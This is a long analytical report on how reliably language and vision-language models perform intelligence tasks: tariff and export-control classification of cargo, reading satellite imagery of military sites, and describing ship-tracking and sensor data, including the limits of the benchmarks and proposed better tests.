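Searching the web helped the GPT-5 agent mainly with the last four digits of the tariff code, which are specific to the United States. It hardly improved the first six, which a foreign ship's papers would share. The agent chose the wrong subheading for about a quarter of the products it put in the right chapter. A chapter is a very coarse label for intelligence purposes, since chapter 76 covers both kitchen foil and high-strength tube.

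Yang and colleagues tried several ways to improve these results, with little success. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 runs barely helped, which suggests the agent tended to repeat its mistakes. Having the agent review its own work lowered accuracy slightly, and giving it the experts' written decision rules cut the best score from 46.8% to 43.8%. Most of the agents' remaining errors were codes that exist but belong to other goods, so a simple look-up would not catch them.

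The newest score on the marketplace products, from May 2026, comes from Zhang and colleagues, a group in China that includes customs staff. Their system follows fixed steps, extracting the product's attributes, retrieving possible headings, and then loading the legal notes that might rule some of them out. With the Qwen3.6-plus model, it chose the right heading for 75.0% of products and the right subheading for 64.2%. When it could offer three candidates, the right heading was among them 91.5% of the time. In 102 of the 158 cases where it chose the wrong heading, it had kept the right one until late in the process but ranked another above it. An analyst would therefore do better with a short list of candidates and reasons than with a single code, although each extra candidate could raise a false alarm.

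Kim and colleagues used 23,355 descriptions of import containers from the Port of Busan in South Korea, which are closer to the material an intelligence analyst works with. They tested models small enough to run on a port's own computers. Without extra training, 11 models scored an average of 14% on six-digit tariff codes. The best retrained model scored 71.6%, with a program that blocked any code not on the official list.

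However, the terminal had no tariff codes for these containers, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate the reference answers. The 71.6% therefore measures agreement with Gemini. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 59% of six-digit codes right on the marketplace products. If Flash was right equally often here, a model that agreed with 71.6% of Flash's codes could be right anywhere from 31% to 87% of the time, depending on how much the two models' errors overlapped.

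### What counts as the right code

The specialists' labels have problems as well. Zhang and colleagues examined the 226 products for which their system's subheading differed from the answer key. A second language model judged each case from the tariff rules, and a person with customs training confirmed or changed the verdict. The researchers concluded that the rules supported their system's answer in 96 cases and the answer key in 34. In 83 cases professionals could reasonably disagree, and in 13 the product description or the label was faulty. For one pair of running shoes, the answer key gave the code for other footwear, although the tariff has a subheading that names training shoes.

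The researchers estimated from this audit that their system's true accuracy was about 85.8%, but their counts give a lower figure. Adding the 96 and 13 cases to the 406 undisputed matches makes 515 of 632, or 81.5%. Even this may be too high, because they were judging their own system and the human reviewer started from a model's verdict. They also didn't check the 406 matches, some of which may be shared errors.

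The audit also conflicts with a check by Yang and colleagues, in which another senior expert recoded a tenth of the products and disagreed with only 2% of the labels. If the audit is right, about 17% of the labels are wrong or faulty. The two results may differ because specialists with similar training share habits, including some that the rules don't support. In that case, the human score of 95.0% partly measures agreement among colleagues, and the gap between people and models is smaller than it looks.

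Customs rulings have legal force, so they are a more reliable answer key than a broker's label. But a ruling settles which code applies to a product as the importer described it, and doesn't show that a later shipment contains that product. Rulings also tend to concern goods that are hard to classify, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31% on them at six digits, against 59% on the marketplace products. However, the product descriptions in the ATLAS test may make classification easier, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them from the full rulings with the correct code in view. They may therefore include the details that decided the case, which a manifest would often omit.

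Physical inspection is the best ground truth for what a ship is carrying, but none of these tests used it. Inspection results are also biased, because officers mostly open containers that already look suspicious. Only inspecting a random sample of containers could show how often ordinary manifests are false.

Even an inspection may not reveal what goods are for. In 2002, US analysts knew the size and alloy of the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA judged that they were for centrifuges, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. After the 2003 invasion, US investigators concluded that rockets were the better explanation. Evaluators testing a model can have a definite answer key for whether a tube is controlled, but often not for whether it is meant for a weapons programme.

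### Tests on export-control lists

There is much less evidence on export control lists than on tariff codes. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a 2026 brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a small trial of Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers gave the model a description or picture of an item and asked for its export control classification number, which identifies an entry on the US Commerce Control List. The model could look up the regulations.

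In the IAPS trial, the model handled several difficult steps, including combining a control entry with a definition from another part of the rules, converting units and recognising an Nvidia circuit board from a picture alone. It also correctly classified a chip-making machine whose name the researcher had mistyped. But in one answer the model remarked that the figures in the description matched the thresholds in a particular entry. That match was a hint built into the question, and a real data sheet would list the same figures among dozens of others. IAPS calls the results preliminary and gives no accuracy rate, so the trial shows that a 2026 model can do this work but not how often it fails.

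IAPS argues that the acceptable number of errors is zero and that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so a model would save work only if it were at least as reliable as a licensing officer. The claim about effort seems too strong when the model answers "controlled", because an officer can compare two numbers in a minute if the model quotes the entry and the relevant line of the data sheet. It is much more convincing when the model answers "not controlled", because the officer has to rule out every entry that might apply. Human officers surely make mistakes too, and nobody can say whether a model is as reliable as they are until someone measures how many they make.

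Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has built a tool that, by its description, compares a product's technical documents with the export control list and proposes entries that might apply. A specialist then makes the decision. The laboratory's description gives no accuracy figures. The most important figure would be how often the tool leaves out the right entry, because the specialist may never think to look for it.

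### Weapons parts and dishonest shippers

Scores on marketplace goods probably overstate how well the same models would code a ship's cargo, because a marketplace listing has a photograph and a list of materials, while a manifest line may have five words. The 632 products also come from only 27 chapters, and many are jewellery or household goods. The Busan records cover more kinds of goods, but they include only 2,012 of the 5,612 subheadings, and 1,576 of those have fewer than ten examples. Average accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model would code goods as rare as centrifuge parts.

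A more serious difference is that marketplace sellers generally want buyers to understand what they are selling, whereas smugglers word their descriptions to lead the reader to an innocent code. Better scores on the tariff tests would not reduce the risk of being misled in this way.

Trade figures can point to some false declarations. *Pattern Recognition of Illicit E-Waste Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (2025) describes a customs tool, not based on a language model, that looks for electronic waste disguised as other goods. The tool uses patterns such as high volume at a low price, which resembles trade in scrap, to estimate how closely trade under each tariff code resembles trade in known waste. It also lists the main trading partners for each code so that inspectors know where to look. But it rates whole codes rather than single shipments, and a few crates of rotor tubes would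 not be visible in a country's trade figures.

Confirmed shipments of weapons parts are too few to make a large test set, and because they are so rare, most alarms would be false. Testers could instead write pairs of cases with the same manifest line, in which one shipment holds controlled tubes and the other holds ordinary ones. Given only the manifest, the model should say that it can't tell whether the tubes are controlled. The testers would then add a data sheet to each case and count how often the model reached the right answer, including when the deciding figure was deep in the file. A third version could contain a forged data sheet that conflicts with the declared weight or price. The test would cover only tricks its writers had thought of, so customs investigators who have handled real smuggling cases should help write it.

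## Reading satellite and drone images

A satellite image can expose a false cargo declaration or an outdated database entry, but only if someone reads it correctly. An image of the Minab school from early 2019 should have shown its football field. Armed forces can now have images read by a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. These models describe scenes fluently but are much less reliable at counting objects or locating them.

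### From pixels to prose

A vision-language model usually cuts an image into small squares called patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. A network trained on a huge set of pictures turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a further step converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same form as word tokens. The language model then receives the image tokens and the question, and writes its answer one token at a time, as it does with a manifest.

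Small objects can get lost in this process. A satellite image of one square kilometre, with pixels that each cover half a metre of ground, is 2,000 pixels wide. To save computation, many systems first shrink such an image, say to 1,000 pixels wide. A lorry 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide then fills about 20 of the 256 pixels in a 16-pixel patch. Three lorries parked side by side may share one patch, and the model has to count them from the single list of numbers that represents it. Some systems cut the image into tiles and keep the full detail, but this takes more computation and can split an object between two tiles.

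In *Seeing Clearly without Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways models fail on small objects. Sometimes the model can't find the object, because its attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image) spreads over irrelevant areas. At other times it attends to the right place, but the object covers too few pixels for the model to recognise it. The model may then guess from what such scenes usually contain, for example reporting an aircraft because there is a runway.

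Liu and colleagues tried to reduce hallucinations by using the model's attention to find the relevant area, cropping the image to it and querying the model again. With GeoZero, a model specialised in overhead images, this cut the share of outputs containing a hallucination from 50% to 39%. The method needs access to the model's internal attention, which suppliers of closed models rarely provide. A simpler cropping method sometimes lowered accuracy, probably because it removed useful context.

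The overhead angle also causes problems, because most training pictures show objects from the side, whereas from above a lorry is a rectangle that can point in any direction. Models also misread whole scenes. *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that called a railway station a large industrial complex with a massive white factory or warehouse. In another example, a model mistook a greyscale image for a colour one and reported ten buildings where there was farmland.

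A radar satellite sends out radio pulses and records how strongly the ground returns them, so brightness in its images depends on shape and material instead of colour. Metal corners look bright, calm water looks black and tall buildings seem to lean towards the satellite. Radar works at night and through cloud, which makes it valuable to armed forces, but most models were trained on few radar images. In *GEOBench-VLM*, Danish, Munir and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o correctly answered 33% of land-use questions on non-optical images and 71% of their general scene questions. Because the questions were different, the sensor may explain only part of the gap.

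### Boxes and sentences

A trained object detector finds only the classes of object its developers chose, such as "aircraft" and "launcher". They train it on images in which people have drawn a box around every example. For a new image, it returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. If it reports six launchers, an analyst can look at the six boxes, reject two that contain lorries and correct the count to four. The analyst can also raise or lower the score needed for an alarm. A written summary such as "several launchers are parked near the hangar" does not identify each launcher, so the analyst cannot check them one by one.

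A detector can't report an object outside its classes or explain what a site is for, and it isn't always more accurate than a language model. *SQuID* (2026) compares GPT-5 with a system that writes a small program to outline objects in the image and count the outlines. On vehicles, the outlining system was right 51% of the time and GPT-5 18%. But the outlining system did worse on buildings and aircraft, and over all 1,054 counting questions it scored 16% against GPT-5's 30%. A buyer therefore needs a separate result for each class of object. Even when the count is wrong, an analyst can see from the outlines which object the program missed.

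### The main tests

GEOBench-VLM has more than 10,000 questions, most with five possible answers, in 31 tasks that range from naming ship types to counting damaged buildings. The best of the 13 models that Danish and colleagues tested, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 41.7%, about twice the score expected from guessing, and GPT-4o came just behind. Those models date from 2024, and GPT-5 later scored 48.2% on 3,211 single-image questions from the benchmark, according to *SQuID*, but the two figures cover different sets of questions. *VRSBench* (2024) combines human-verified captions, questions and object locations. It contains only colour images, so it can't test how a model handles radar, infrared or changes over time.

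A newer benchmark covers military sites. In *RRS-10K*, Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 43 vision-language models on 10,738 satellite images from 24 countries. The images show launch sites, training grounds, radar facilities, ports, barracks and airports. Several of the researchers work at the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university.

| Task in RRS-10K | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Best of 43 models |
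|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the type of site | 61% | 58% | 82% | 82% |
| Infer what the site is used for | 40% | 41% | 67% | 67% |
| Count objects | 59% | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| Draw a box around a described object | 50% | 26% | 0% | 50% |
| Recognise that an object is absent | 89% | 87% | 87% | 99% |
| Identify a change between images | 94% | 86% | 87% | 94% |
| Infer the season or similar conditions | 55% | 55% | 51% | 63% |
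| Answer from an image with added noise | 54% | 68% | 72% | 80% |

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. GPT-5.4 was one of the models tested, and it also drafted many of the questions and answers, which people then corrected. Two unrelated models have identical scores on every task except captioning, which looks like the result of copying errors. The percentages suggest that each task had about 470 questions, so a score near 60% could be off by four or five points through chance alone. All the images come from optical satellites. The developers of the three named models have since released newer models.

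### Asking about objects that aren't there

The POPE method tests for invented objects with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a ship in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent ones. The hardest questions are about absent objects that usually appear with what is visible, such as an aircraft when the image shows an empty runway.

The equal split matters because many models tend to answer "yes", which Zhou and colleagues attribute to training data with too few negative answers. In one case they examined, "no" was the likelier answer in several of the model's middle layers, but "yes" was likelier in the last one. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% on a balanced test, but 80% if the right answer is "yes" four times in five. A separate RRS-10K task on whether an object is present may be unbalanced in this way. Two weak older models,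 LLaVA-1.5 and VideoLLaMA2, both scored exactly 82.3% on it, well above many stronger models. They may have given the same answer every time, although another copying error could also explain the match.

HallusionBench, a test on general pictures described in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), deals with the bias toward agreeing by pairing a true claim with a falsified version. A model that agrees with everything gets one claim in each pair wrong.

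Analysts can also unintentionally ask misleading questions, such as where the ship is in an image that has none. Zhou and colleagues included many such questions in a set of 2,023 about overhead images. Experts reviewed samples of the answers from seven older open models and judged between 36% and 69% of them free of hallucination. In three models, adding a warning to the prompt that the question might mention things not in the image raised the share of hallucination-free answers by 4 to 7 percentage points, as scored by an automated grader.

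An agency with classified images would need a grader that runs on its own network. Zhou and colleagues built a small one, but it passed too many answers. It passed 87% of the answers from the model Qwen2-VL, while experts passed 68% of the sample they graded.

Newer models are much better at recognizing when an object is absent, with RRS-10K scores of 87 to 99%. But an 11% error rate would produce about 1,100 false reports of objects in a search of 10,000 images of empty land.

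### Counting and locating

Zhang and Wang found that GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, captioned them well but counted objects in them badly (*Good at captioning, bad at counting*, 2024). Newer models still count badly. Each counting question in the GEOBench-VLM benchmark offers the right answer and four wrong ones, which are 20% and 40% above and below it. If an image shows 50 vehicles, the choices are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, so a model only has to estimate to within about 10%. GPT-5 chose correctly in 30% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

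Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, an open model, has the best counting score on RRS-10K, 64%. Liu and colleagues compared ten models on the counting questions of another benchmark, MME-RealWorld-RS, and all of them scored between 8% and 19%. A counting score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images were used. Several models tested on GEOBench-VLM also became less accurate as the number of objects grew. Multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well the models would count for an analyst, who would ask how many launchers are at a base without supplying a list of answers.

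To test locating, a tester asks for a box around a described object and compares it with the correct box:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

A box commonly passes if its overlap with the correct box is at least 0.5, which allows a box of the right size to be off by a third of its width. GPT-4o reached that mark on fewer than 1% of the GEOBench-VLM questions. *GeoSolver* (2026) reports that commercial models' average overlap was typically below 0.15. Its own model was trained on overhead images, and 68% of the boxes it drew on one dataset had an overlap of at least 0.75. The weakness therefore seems to come largely from a lack of suitable training.

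GPT-5.4's score of 50% in RRS-10K suggests that general models are improving, but GPT-5.4 also wrote the descriptions of the objects to be found, which may have helped it. Gemini 3 Flash scored exactly zero, as did several strong Qwen models, most likely because they wrote coordinates in a format that the scoring program was not written to handle. A military tester should rule out such a mismatch before rejecting a model. Locating objects matters even when the user wants only a count, because without boxes around the objects, an analyst has to recount the whole image to check the answer.

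### Change and damage

At Minab, the useful question was what had changed since the database entry was written. A change test gives a model images of one place from different dates. On GEOBench-VLM's questions about changes in farm ponds, four models from 2024 scored between 17% and 21%, no better than guessing. Scores on RRS-10K were far higher, at 86% to 94%, but its changes at military sites may have been easier to see, so comparing the two tests doesn't show that models have improved.

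Many differences between two images, such as fallen leaves, dry rivers and longer shadows, have no military meaning. A model that reported a change in every pair would flag every new wall but still be useless, so test sets need plenty of pairs in which only the season or the light differs. The best RRS-10K model answered only 63% of the questions about season and similar conditions correctly, which suggests that models could easily confuse seasonal change with new construction.

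Damage assessment is also difficult because much damage cannot be seen from above. A missile that enters through a wall, for example, can burn out a building and leave the roof intact. GPT-4o chose the right answer to 57% of the GEOBench-VLM questions about the number of damaged buildings and 63% of those about the type of disaster. These results are from 2024 and concern disasters, not air strikes. In war, overestimating damage can mean that a working target is not struck again, and underestimating it can lead to a second strike that hits people who have come to help.

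### A good caption with a wrong count

Many benchmarks score free-form descriptions by their similarity to a reference caption that a person has written or checked. For example, a reference caption might read, "Six launch vehicles are parked in two rows beside the northern runway."

| Caption from the model | True? | Words also in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Nine fuel trucks are parked in two rows beside the northern runway. | No | 9 of 12 |
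| Half a dozen rocket launchers stand in double file by the runway's north edge. | Yes | 2 of 14 |

The caption with the wrong count and the wrong vehicles scores much higher on word overlap than the true caption. BERTScore, a more refined measure, converts every word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. Synonyms therefore raise the true caption's score, but the errors barely lower the false one's, because "six" and "nine" are both small numbers, "launch vehicles" and "fuel trucks" are both vehicles, and the other nine words match perfectly.

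The results for real models show the same weakness. Sphinx had the highest BERTScore in GEOBench-VLM but got only 19% of the counting questions right, slightly less than guessing would give. In RRS-10K, DeepSeek-OCR, a model built to read text in images, had a caption score of 89, above Gemini 3 Flash's 85, but scored below 1% on counting and on naming the type of site. Guessing would have done far better, so DeepSeek-OCR probably failed to answer in the required form. Even so, a measure that ranks its captions above Gemini's doesn't show which model is better at interpreting images of military sites.

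A tester can instead check every object, number and position in a caption separately, as with the claims in a text summary. Liu and colleagues came closer to this with 371 questions on overhead images. Each model wrote out its reasoning and its answer, and three other models judged whether the image supported all of it. The eight models tested without the cropping remedy, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, made at least one unsupported statement in 47 to 61% of their outputs. Wrong objects and wrong attributes were the most common errors. The judges were also fallible, and when two agreed, the third gave the same verdict in 79 to 93% of cases, depending on which judge it was.

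### Civilian or military?

In one RRS-10K task, models classify a site as civilian, military or dual-use, which is close to the decision that went wrong at Minab. Gemini 3 Flash got 87% right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 50%, and GPT-5.4 got 30%, roughly what guessing among three answers would give. Phi-3-Vision, a small model that did poorly on most other tasks, scored highest at 97%.

That ranking makes sense if "military" is nearly always the right answer, as it may well be in a collection of military images. A model that called everything military would then score very high, and one that called an airport or a port dual-use would lose points. If so, the task can't show whether a model would recognise a school inside a former military compound.

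A better test would pair barracks with schools, clinics and warehouses of similar size and layout, in equal numbers. Testers would report separately how often the model called a civilian building military and how often it made the opposite mistake. They would also include buildings that have changed use, and give the model the old database label in half the cases. A large rise in errors when the label is present would show that the model was repeating the database instead of reading the image.

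### When the images change

A good test score applies only to images like those in the test. If a navy tests a model on images with 30-centimetre pixels and then uses it on images with one-metre pixels, a 12-metre launcher will span 12 pixels instead of 40. Snow can hide the roads and markings that identify a base, and a model tuned on desert airfields may fail on forested ones. A model can also score well on average across 24 countries and still be wrong nearly every time in one of them. Drones fly lower than satellites, so objects fill more pixels, but the camera's angle and height keep changing, and scores on satellite images are a poor guide to how a model will perform on drone video.

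Testers can measure such shifts by keeping all the images from one sensor, season or region out of the model's tuning data and reporting the results on them separately. Famous military bases make poor test cases because the model may have learned about them from captioned pictures on the internet.

Lai and colleagues tested poor viewing conditions by adding random noise to some images and covering random parts of others. GPT-4o did best with noise, at 80%, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 54%, so newer models don't always handle noise better. Camouflage deliberately hides the parts that identify an object, such as a launcher's tubes, so accuracy on randomly covered images probably overstates accuracy against camouflage. A realistic test needs images of real equipment under real nets, taken with the sensor that the force will use.

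Decoys raise a different problem, because a good decoy looks real from above. A model that reports an inflatable launcher as a real one has described what the image shows, but its report is still wrong. Better image reading won't fix this if nothing in the image distinguishes the decoy from a real launcher. Other evidence might, since a heat sensor may show that the engine is always cold, and a series of images may show that the launcher never moves. Testers should give the model such evidence alongside the image and count how often its report changes.

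## Reading ship tracks, radar and other sensor data as text

Ships, aircraft and ground sensors report columns of numbers almost continuously, while satellite images of a port may be days apart. Developers turn the numbers into prose in two ways. In the raw-number design, they give a language model the readings as text and ask it what the readings show. In the narrated design, conventional software such as a ship tracker or vehicle classifier analyses the readings, and the model only puts the results into words.

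Ship-tracking broadcasts illustrate both designs. International rules require ships above 300 gross tons and all passenger ships to carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), though warships are exempt. Each message gives the ship's identity number, position, speed, course and voyage details. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) explain in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* that the position comes from the ship's own GPS receiver and that messages follow every 2 seconds to 3 minutes, depending on the ship's type and speed. AIS therefore records a ship's reported position, which may differ from its actual position.

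### Raw numbers as text

A language model receives numbers as pieces of text, called tokens, rather than as quantities. A latitude of 25.0657, for example, may be split into "25", ".", "065" and "7". Speeds of 9.9 and 10.1 knots are almost equal but may share only the token for the decimal point. The model has to learn from examples how tokens relate, and its design doesn't guarantee that it will compare or add numbers correctly.

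Length is another difficulty. A ship that transmits every ten seconds sends 8,640 messages a day. In *Using LLMs for Analyzing AIS Data*, Merten, Dejaegere and Sakr (2025) reduced one day's data on 300 ships around Denmark to five columns and one record per ship every five minutes, which still leaves up to 86,400 rows. One of their 27 test questions asks which ships came within 500 metres of a given ship, but a ship at 15 knots covers 2.3 km in five minutes, so thinning the data could remove the evidence of a brief meeting. Retrieval can shorten the input instead, as *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data* (2026) proposes for body-worn sensors, but it can miss relevant data.

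Units and missing readings can also mislead a model. AIS uses 102.3 knots for "speed not available" and 511 degrees for "heading not available", so a model that treats these values as real readings could report an impossibly fast cargo ship. *Context-Enriched Natural Language Descriptions of Vessel Trajectories* (Patroumpas, Troupiotis-Kapeliaris and colleagues, 2026) builds trip records in which the "heading" field holds the ship's course while it sails straight but the change of course while it turns. One ship sailing south-west has a turn with the value 16. A model that read this as a course would report that the ship was heading nearly north.

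### How well models read a series of measurements

Early results were poor. In *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent thousands of scenarios and write code that produced a matching series of numbers for each. Models then saw only the numbers and chose which of four descriptions fitted them. People with experience in data science chose correctly in 66.1% of cases and GPT-4 in 33.5%, against 25% for guessing. On another set of questions, each about a single series, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the numbers and 92.6% without them, so it could answer most of the questions from their wording alone. Any test of how well a model reads sensor data needs to check how well the model answers without the data.

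The best recent evidence is *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 4,084 questions about the real records of 200 people who wore health sensors. Each record holds up to 500 days of measurements such as heart rate, steps and sleep. Every question has ten options, so guessing scores 10%. The 14 models tested scored between 19.6% and 72.9%. When the researchers withheld all the sensor readings, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 60.2% to 17.3%, so most of its right answers depended on the data.

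| Model | Questions on the measurements | Questions on what they mean for health | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 67.8% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.3% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.0% | 63.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4, able to run code | 72.9% | 68.1% | 71.3% |

Of the 14 models, 13 did better at interpreting the record than at computing what was in it. A model that computes poorly could give a sensible explanation of a ship movement that never happened. Letting GPT-5.4 write and run code removed most of the gap between the two skills. Changing the layout of the text changed GPT-5.4's overall score by less than 2 points, but replacing the text with charts cut the score to 37% or less.

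Models also relied on prior assumptions about the data. When two measurements were obviously connected, such as steps and energy burned, GPT-5.4 judged the strength of the link correctly in 63% of cases. When an equally strong link could be found only in the data, such as the one between resting heart rate and stress, it was right in about 15% of cases, though this figure is based on few questions. A model that reads ship tracks might similarly report what tankers usually do instead of what the tracked tanker did.

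These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because Lee and colleagues kept only patterns that were strong and stable enough to have one clear answer, while an analyst's hardest cases are the unclear ones. The models in the table are also no longer the newest.

*CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) also found that even leading commercial models struggled with numerical detail when describing a time series. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on descriptions whose facts had been computed by ordinary code. It beat GPT-5.4-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, at stating facts about several linked series, but both scored low, at 0.283 and 0.203 on a scale that apparently runs to 1. For industrial machines, *FailureSensorIQ* (2025) reports that strong reasoning models came close to experts on questions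 about sensors and failures, but that their scores dropped sharply when the testers altered the questions.

### Raw ship data

In *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models*, Platt and Nayak (2025) tested the raw-number design on AIS data. They retrained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions covering 200 to 500 ships at a time in US waters. Each question came with an average of about 74,000 tokens of data. An earlier attempt with Llama 3.1 failed because the model invented ship positions.

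The retrained model got 75 of 100 hand-checked answers right. It gave reasoning in 98% of its answers, including at least 23 of the 25 wrong ones, so a reader could not have spotted the errors by checking whether an answer came with an explanation. The model correctly answered 8 of 13 questions about changes in speed and heading. It also got all seven questions on unusual behaviour right, but seven are too few to show much.

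Even the 75% score is hard to interpret. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote both the questions and the reference answers, so the score partly measures agreement with two other models. An answer counted as right if its numbers, including positions, were within 10% of the reference. Taken literally, this means a latitude of 33 degrees would count as right when the reference was 30, an error of about 330 km.

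### Letting software read and the model write

Patroumpas and colleagues use ordinary code, rather than the language model, to analyze ship tracks. Their program marks a ship as stopped when its speed is below 0.5 knots, and detects turns, slow movement and gaps in the signal by similar rules. It then divides the track into trips and episodes, and adds nearby ports, weather and water depth. The language model receives the resulting list of episodes and describes the trip. For 460 passenger-ship trips in and around Danish waters, the program reduced 212,203 positions to 3,332 episodes.

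The researchers also asked five open models for each trip's total duration and distance. The best, gpt-oss-120b, was off by an average of 1.5% on duration, but by 88% on its worst trip. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was off by 114% on average. The largest errors for gpt-oss-20b were exactly the same as those for gpt-oss-120b on both duration and distance, so the cause may be one trip's data or the definition of what counts as part of a trip. Either way, code that has already measured every episode can also add them up, so leaving the sum to the model creates an avoidable risk.

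Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the descriptions and gave gpt-oss-120b an average of 4.96 out of 5 for faithfulness to the input. No person checked these grades. Patroumpas and colleagues print an example in which the record shows the ship stopped "in PUTTGARDEN port", but the description says it stopped in the port's "anchorage area". The instructions to the model used the word "anchorage" for port stops, which probably explains the change. The change is small, but a ship can unload containers at a berth and usually can't at anchor.

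The narrated design can distort the data in larger ways. In *The Risks, Challenges, and Potential Opportunities With GenAI*, Schaefer, Tomaselli and colleagues (2026) describe a US Army prototype that uses microphones and ground-vibration sensors to detect vehicles. One small classifier decides whether a vehicle is present, and a second then identifies its type. They suggest that generative AI could answer soldiers' questions and explain the output in plain language. Suppose the first classifier is 62% sure that a vehicle is present, and the second is 55% sure that any such vehicle is a tank. If both figures are accurate, the chance of a tank is only about 34%, but a model could easily write "a tank is approaching".

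A language model also repeats errors in its input that it can't detect. Radar returns a series of echoes, and tracking software works out which ones belong to the same object. If two boats pass close together, the software may join their paths into one track. The language model receives only that track, so it may describe a single boat that turned back. AIS has a similar problem when two ships use the same identity number.

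### Gaps and false positions

Suppose a ship's AIS record shows it sailing at 14 knots, then nothing for 5 hours and 20 minutes, then sailing at 14 knots again. A model might write that the ship "switched off its transponder to avoid detection", but the record shows only that no receiver picked up the ship during that time. The common phrase "went dark" also suggests that someone caused the gap.

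How far away the ship reappears can narrow down what happened. At 14 knots it would cover about 75 nautical miles during the gap. If it reappears that far away, it had no time for a detour or a stop unless it also sped up. If it reappears 40 miles away, about two and a half hours are unaccounted for. That is enough time to meet another ship, but the ship may also have sailed slowly or had an engine fault.

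A gap in a ship's track is more suspicious in places where innocent ships rarely have one. In an area with poor reception, where 90% of innocent ships also show a gap, a gap raises the odds of evasion by a factor of 1.1 at most. Where only 2% of innocent ships show one, a gap can raise the odds by a factor of 50. If one ship in 1,000 is evading detection in that second area, a ship with a gap has only about a 5% chance of being one of them.

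Positions can also be false while the signal is strong. A transmitter on land or in the air can overpower GPS over a wide area and cause ships to broadcast wrong positions without their crews' involvement. Raymaker and colleagues searched AIS data from more than 367,000 ships between November 2024 and February 2025 for this interference, called spoofing. Their program predicted each ship's next position from its recent movement and flagged reports more than 5 km from the prediction, speeds above 60 knots and positions on land. It then searched for places where many ships showed such errors together.

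The researchers found 31 zones, at least 22 of which had strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Strait of Hormuz, more than a year before the Iran war. Another was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground months later after a spoofing incident. They had no independent record of the ships' true positions, but 13 of the zones matched outside reports of spoofing.

A summary could easily lose the uncertainty in these findings, for instance by describing 31 zones of unusual data as 31 spoofing zones. The number of ships counted as affected also depends on the definition. Near the Canary Islands, the peak monthly count was 7 when a ship counted only if most of its reports over half an hour were impossible, and 403 when a single impossible report was enough.

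The table lists several causes that a narrator could mistake for evasion. It combines the checks that Raymaker and colleagues use with similar checks for gaps.

| Cause | What the AIS record shows | What helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers lose coverage | A gap | Other ships regularly disappear in the same place |
| Someone jams GPS | Gaps or missing positions | Many ships lose their positions at the same time |
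| The crew switches AIS off | A gap | Ships nearby keep reporting |
| Someone spoofs GPS in the area | Jumps, circles or straight lines | Ships under many flags show the same pattern |
| The ship falsifies its own position | A false track, which may look normal | Only this ship is affected, and radar or an image disagrees |
| Two ships share an identity number | Jumps between distant places | The name, call sign or flag changes too |
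| The transmitter is faulty | Frequent errors | The ship's details stay the same and the errors persist |

Most of these checks need data on other ships, so a model that receives only one ship's track cannot make them, however well it reads numbers. Patroumpas and colleagues reduce the danger by telling the model that gaps occur and forbidding it to explain anything, but an intelligence officer will usually want to know why a ship disappeared.

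Testers could measure how often a model invents a motive for gaps in a ship's track. They would take complete tracks, delete a few hours from each, have the model describe them and count the descriptions that mention evasion. Every such claim would be false because the testers made the gaps. Neither Platt and Nayak nor Patroumpas and colleagues report such a test.

### How close the tests are to military use

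The data in the two AIS studies and the users of the Army prototype come closest to military use, but all three projects are still far from an intelligence report on a suspect ship. The Danish data covered passenger trips between ten chosen ports, with very few gaps, and the ships presumably had no reason to hide. Platt and Nayak warn that their model may miss spoofing techniques absent from its training data and that its performance outside US waters is unpredictable. Schaefer and colleagues warn that hallucinations could send forces after a threat that doesn't exist, but they report no test of the explanations a model would give.

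Some developers combine the two designs by training a model to take in ship movements directly. *AIS-LLM* (2025) predicts a ship's path with an average error of 0.43 nautical miles, flags unusual behaviour and explains its forecasts. Its developers generated the unusual test tracks artificially, so the results don't show how it would perform against a crew trying to deceive it.

### Commercial claims to track US forces

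Companies claim much more than these studies support. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* described two Hangzhou firms that combine AI with open data. MizarVision, founded in 2021, uses satellite images, flight signals and AIS to follow US forces. It claims to have quickly located American weapons in the Middle East before the Iran war, and to have tracked the US build-up before the capture of Venezuela's president "months in advance". Jing'an Technology claims to have locked onto more than 100 US warships within days and recorded over 100,000 military-related movements.

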